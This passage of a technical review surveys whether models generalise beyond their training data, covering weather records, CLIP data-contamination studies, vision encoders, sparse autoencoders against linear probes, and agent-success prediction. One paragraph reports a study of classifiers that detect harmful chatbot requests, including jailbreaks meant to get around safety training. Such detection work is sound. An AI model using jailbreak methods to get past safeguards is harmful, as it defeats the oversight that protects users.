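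The choice of weather data also affects the result. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain 622,799 and 795,818 record-breaking cases, but only 317,268 appear in both. The learned systems clearly outperformed the physical ensemble on the reconstruction used to fine-tune them, while results on the other were mixed. They also did better on measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin. In the station data, 50 to 52 percent of records lay above all their forecasts, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the physical ensemble.

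These results are evidence against a fixed ceiling, at least for heat, but Wessel and colleagues say the results don't rule out limits on extrapolation. A record in these studies is a new maximum for one place and one month. A temperature of 40 degrees was new for London in July 2022 but not for the planet, so a global model may have learned about such heat from other places. Many records may therefore be new combinations of place, season and temperature. A more direct test is to remove extreme events from the training data, retrain the model, and see whether it can still forecast them.

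## Large pretrained models

As described earlier, pretrained encoders did better on PUG animals with new backgrounds, starting weights mattered more than the choice of method on domain benchmarks, and language models can learn tasks from examples in the prompt. Broad pretraining may teach general features and skills, as autoencoders and meta-learning were meant to do. But it may just widen the training distribution until it includes the test cases. The best way to tell is to retrain the model without the data that covers those cases.

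### Removing test-like images from the training data

CLIP learns to give an image and its caption similar codes, called embeddings. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog", so it needs no labelled examples. It does well on sketches of the ImageNet classes (ImageNet-Sketch) and on other artistic renditions of them (ImageNet-R).

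In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) looked for test images in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images used to train CLIP models. LAION-400M contained near-copies of 3.1 percent of the ImageNet-Sketch images, while the ImageNet training set contained near-copies of 0.04 percent.

They then took a version of the collection without duplicates, about 200 million images, and added the ImageNet training images. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and removed every web image that was more similar to the sketch than that one, so the remaining data were no closer to the sketches than ImageNet is. Removing these 8.3 million images lowered the accuracy of a newly trained CLIP model on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2 to 44.8 percent. The same procedure for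 ImageNet-R removed 5.7 million images and lowered accuracy from 72.9 to 69.5 percent.

A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to get about 14 percent of the sketches right, so CLIP kept an advantage of about 30 points. However, many sketches were still in its training data. For a test sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats, so the test may have required only a new combination of a familiar style and a familiar animal.

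The follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), removed the whole style from the training data. The researchers labelled thousands of images by hand as natural or renditions, trained a classifier on these labels, and kept 57 million images that it classified as natural with high confidence. They also used it to find at least 11 million renditions that the 2023 study had failed to remove. The table gives the average accuracy of models trained on 57 million images each, measured on test sets that the researchers cleaned in the same way.

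| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but did not reduce accuracy on natural images. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs alone would eliminate it.

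The 2024 paper concludes that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". This is a fair criticism of the usual test scores but slightly too strong as a description of the models. An accuracy of 17.8 percent is far above random guessing with hundreds of classes. When the researchers gradually added renditions, models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. Training on photographs had made a new style easier for CLIP to learn. This is the kind of benefit meta-learning is supposed to provide, although CLIP was not trained on episodes.

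The two studies are compatible. CLIP seems to perform well on images of an object in a familiar style, even if that combination was rare or absent in training, but much less well when the style itself was absent.

### Masked autoencoders on unfamiliar images

Because training data matter so much, comparing two pretrained encoders reveals little about their training methods unless both were trained on the same data. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO on the same images with the same architecture, and the two reached similar accuracy on ImageNet. Their embeddings still differed: CLIP's were more sensitive to object categories and written text, and DINO's to colours and styles.

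DINO's successors are among the strongest encoders trained without captions. They learn by self-distillation, in which an encoder learns to match the codes of a slowly updated copy of itself. *DINOv3* (2025) tests generalisation to new domains with a linear classifier trained only on ImageNet photographs. Compared with DINOv2, accuracy rose by 10 points on ImageNet-R, 6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and from unusual angles. DINOv3 did about as well on the two rendition sets as PE, a leading contrastive encoder trained with captions. However, DINOv3 is larger than DINOv2 and was trained on many more images, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the training method.

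There is less evidence about masked autoencoders. In the corruption tests by Van Assel and colleagues described earlier, a masked autoencoder lost far more accuracy than DINO. Yang and colleagues conclude that their masked autoencoder is better than or comparable to DINOv3, but the web images it was trained on may well include scenes similar to those in the tests.

*VISReg* (2026) proposes a training method for JEPA-style encoders. It points to a lack of out-of-distribution evaluations in earlier work and adds datasets of chest X-rays, galaxies and aerial photographs. *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)* (2026) tests masked autoencoders on difficult and corrupted photographs without adapting the encoder. It compares two forms of masked training, so it doesn't show whether masking is better or worse than self-distillation.

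A possible weakness of masked training is that it fills the code with information about position. Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, gave encoders both photographs and artificial noise. A direction in the code that responds the same way to both can't represent what the picture shows. In every encoder trained with masking, the most prominent of these directions indicated whether a patch was on the left or right, or at the top or bottom. DINO, which uses no masking, didn't have this pattern.

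A patch's position helps a model fill it in but rarely helps it identify an object. The same pattern appeared in I-JEPA, which predicts codes instead of pixels, so pixel reconstruction can't be the only cause. Suppressing the directions in the code that carry position information improved image segmentation and classification without retraining. The useful information was therefore already in the code but partly obscured. The tests used ordinary images, so they don't show that position information causes failures on new domains.

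### What an embedding needs for new combinations

An encoder that handles new combinations should produce embeddings from which a simple classifier can read each property, whatever the other properties are. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove what this requires. Each property must add its own fixed contribution to the embedding, and changes in different properties must move the embedding in perpendicular (orthogonal) directions. For size and shape, this means

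z = u(size) + u(shape)

(u(large) − u(small)) · (u(square) − u(heart)) = 0

To see why the second condition matters, consider embeddings that satisfy only the first:

| | Heart | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Small | (0, 0) | (1.5, 1) |
| Large | (2, 0) | (3.5, 1) |

Suppose a linear classifier learns to recognise size from every combination except the small square. Training by gradient descent leads to the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups, which here is the line where the first number equals 1. The small square has a first number of 1.5, so the classifier labels it large. If being a square added (0, 1) instead of (1.5, 1), the small square would be at (0, 1) and the classifier would label it correctly.

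The proof assumes a fixed encoder, a linear classifier and properties that each have two values. The classifier must be right about every combination and give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set it learned from. Uselis and colleagues call this last requirement an idealisation. In the example, a classifier trained without the large square, instead of the small one, would get the missing case right. An embedding can therefore violate the theorem's conditions and still support many new combinations, but not all of them reliably.

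Uselis and colleagues measured how closely CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models match this structure on three sets of images, including dSprites and MPI3D. They estimated the contribution of each property value by averaging the embeddings of all images that shared it, then added these contributions to predict each image's embedding. The predictions had an R² of 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The directions for different properties were closer to perpendicular than in an untrained network, with an average cosine of about 0.1 compared with 0.32, where 0 is exactly perpendicular.

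Current models thus have only some of the required structure. Linear classifiers trained on a tenth of all combinations were more accurate on new combinations when the underlying model had more of this structure. This correlation fits the theory, but the models differ in many ways, and better training could improve both the structure and the accuracy.

### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

Language models represent text as lists of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder converts the activations at one point in the model into a much longer list of numbers, called features, only a few of which are nonzero for any given input. One feature might respond to mentions of living rooms. If the features correspond to real concepts, a classifier that uses a few of them should avoid learning accidental patterns in its training data and work better on unfamiliar text. The natural baseline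 is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on the activations.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, eight of which had out-of-distribution test sets. Some of these test sets changed the language of the text, and others replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The linear probes transferred better overall. Sparse autoencoders also gave no consistent advantage when examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

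One reason was that the classifiers relied on irrelevant features. To recognise the phrase "living room", one classifier used eight features, including one for objects related to scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised its AUC by 0.024 on the shifted test. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

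Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025 on a more practical task, training classifiers to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. Some requests contained jailbreaks, instructions meant to get around a model's safety training. The training data included four jailbreaks, and the out-of-distribution test used two others and requests from different datasets.

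Linear probes were nearly perfect even on this test. A classifier using about 20 sparse features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Training the sparse autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also transferred less well when applied to the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder had lost relevant information. This resembles the earlier example in which an autoencoder kept the background brightness and dropped the whisker mark.

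The features did help Smith and colleagues find differences in formatting between the harmful and harmless training requests. They removed these differences before the comparison, which also benefited the linear probes. The probes' advantage might have been smaller on the original data.

The features may also differ from the concepts that researchers hope to find. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports an experiment on artificial data with known features. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, although they explained about 71 percent of the variance. Good reconstruction was again poor evidence that an autoencoder had found the right factors.

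### Why sparse coding can succeed where both fail

Linear probes also have a weakness, which *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) traces to superposition. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has numbers in its activations, so the concepts have to share those numbers.

Suppose two numbers encode three concepts. Each concept has a strength between 0 and 1, and at most two are active at once. Each adds its strength times a fixed vector: (1, 0) for concept 1, (0, 1) for concept 2, and (−1, −1) for concept 3. The training examples combine concept 1 with concept 2, or concept 2 with concept 3.

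A linear probe has to detect whether concept 1 has a strength above 0.5. In training, it can do this perfectly by checking whether the first activation is above 0.5. But if concept 1 has strength 0.9 and concept 3 has strength 0.8, a pairing absent from training, the activations are (0.1, −0.8). The first activation is below 0.5, so the probe misses concept 1.

*Sparse coding* instead searches for the active concepts separately in each input. If y is the list of activations and the columns of W are the directions of the concepts, together called the dictionary, it looks for the code h that minimises

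½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

As in vector networks, the code has to reproduce its input with few active components. In the example, the only way to produce (0.1, −0.8) with at most two concepts is to give concept 1 a strength of 0.9 and concept 3 a strength of 0.8. With a small λ, the search gets very close to this answer even though the pairing is new.

A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with an encoder that computes the code in one pass, and this encoder can come to rely on which concepts usually occur together. Experiments on artificial data by Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggested that the main problem was the dictionary rather than this shortcut, which they had initially suspected. Keeping a sparse autoencoder's dictionary but replacing its encoder with a search barely improved the results. With the true dictionary, the search was right about 97 percent of the time on new combinations,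 even with 10,000 concepts. The search through an image decoder described in an earlier section likewise works only if the decoder is right.

In practice, the dictionary has to be learned too. A classical method that alternates between searching for codes and improving the dictionary reached 92 percent on new combinations with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83 percent for linear probes. With many more concepts, it failed to learn a good dictionary and did worse than the probes. More training data helped this method but not the sparse autoencoders.

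The theorem by Uselis and colleagues has a related limit. It requires an embedding with at least as many dimensions as properties, so no linear classifier can handle every combination under superposition. Sparse coding avoids this limit because it is nonlinear and only has to handle combinations of a few active concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider a million concepts with 100 active at a time. Recovering them by search would take roughly 920 dimensions, while a linear method would take 20,000, which is more than the roughly 4,000 that many language models have.

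It is unclear how much of this applies to real language models. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8 percent accuracy, linear probes 95.6 and a sparse autoencoder 94.6. The theory predicts this order, but the test texts were of the same kind as the training texts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds combinations of concepts in natural language. Google DeepMind's linear probes transferred almost perfectly, which shows that superposition doesn't always cause problems when the data change.

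### Predicting whether an AI agent will succeed

A study from October 2026 applies meta-learning to the behaviour of language models that work as agents. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, wanted to predict from the record of an agent's actions, and the responses it received, whether the agent had completed its task. Their system, Precog-RM, is based on prototypical networks and works as follows:

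1. A pretrained text encoder, whose weights stay fixed, turns each action and each response into a list of numbers.
2. A small transformer compresses the whole attempt into a code of 128 numbers.
3. For each task, the system averages the codes of a few successful attempts and those of a few failed ones.
4. It predicts success or failure for a new attempt according to which average is closer.

Training on many tasks adjusts the transformer to place successful and failed attempts at the same task far apart. The attempts came from three language models on three benchmarks covering customer service, software function calls and medical diagnosis. All test tasks were absent from training.

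When Precog-RM had trained on attempts by one language model, its average AUC on attempts by another was 0.795. Training on attempts by two models raised the AUC on the third to 0.835, close to the AUC of about 0.86 for models it had trained on. The tasks were the same in each case, so the improvement came from the variety of models.

On an unseen benchmark, however, Precog-RM did no better than the same system with an untrained transformer, and sometimes did worse. A lack of examples wasn't the cause, because it still received labelled attempts at each new task. Adding a second training benchmark didn't help, but two is still very few. In the synthetic experiments by Goddard and colleagues, meta-learning generalised to distant tasks only after practice on a wide range of tasks. More benchmarks might therefore help, but this experiment can't settle that.

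Transfer between models is useful even without transfer between benchmarks. Gill and colleagues used Precog-RM to stop attempts early while training a small language model on customer-service tasks, with example attempts from a different, larger model. This cut training computation by 47 percent. The trained model completed 31.9 percent of the test tasks, compared with 35.0 percent after full training and 20.8 percent before training.

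### New mathematical results

AI systems solved long-open mathematical problems in 2026. These problems had no published solutions to copy, so solving them contradicts the claim that such models can only interpolate, if interpolating means repeating or blending answers from their training data.

Such results are still compatible with the weaker claim that models succeed by combining familiar ideas. A proof can be a major discovery even if it only combines known techniques in a way nobody had tried.

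Mathematics also avoids the obstacle described in the first section. Training data between 0 and 1 can't determine whether a function bends at x = 1, but the definitions in a mathematical problem determine whether a proof is correct, even for numbers far larger than any in the training data. A model can check the steps of a proof and try again if one fails, but it needs a measurement or a reliable simulation to check a prediction about an unfamiliar material.

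Language models' success in mathematics is not evidence for autoencoders, since these models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. Meta-learning is a more plausible contributor if one accepts the GPT-3 paper's description of pretraining as an outer loop. But the model's knowledge of mathematics, its later training and the computation spent on the problem could also contribute, and the successes alone don't show how much each factor matters. Isolating the effect of meta-learning would require a controlled comparison, like the one with CLIP, between two models that attempt the same problems and differ only in whether their training encourages learning from examples in the prompt.
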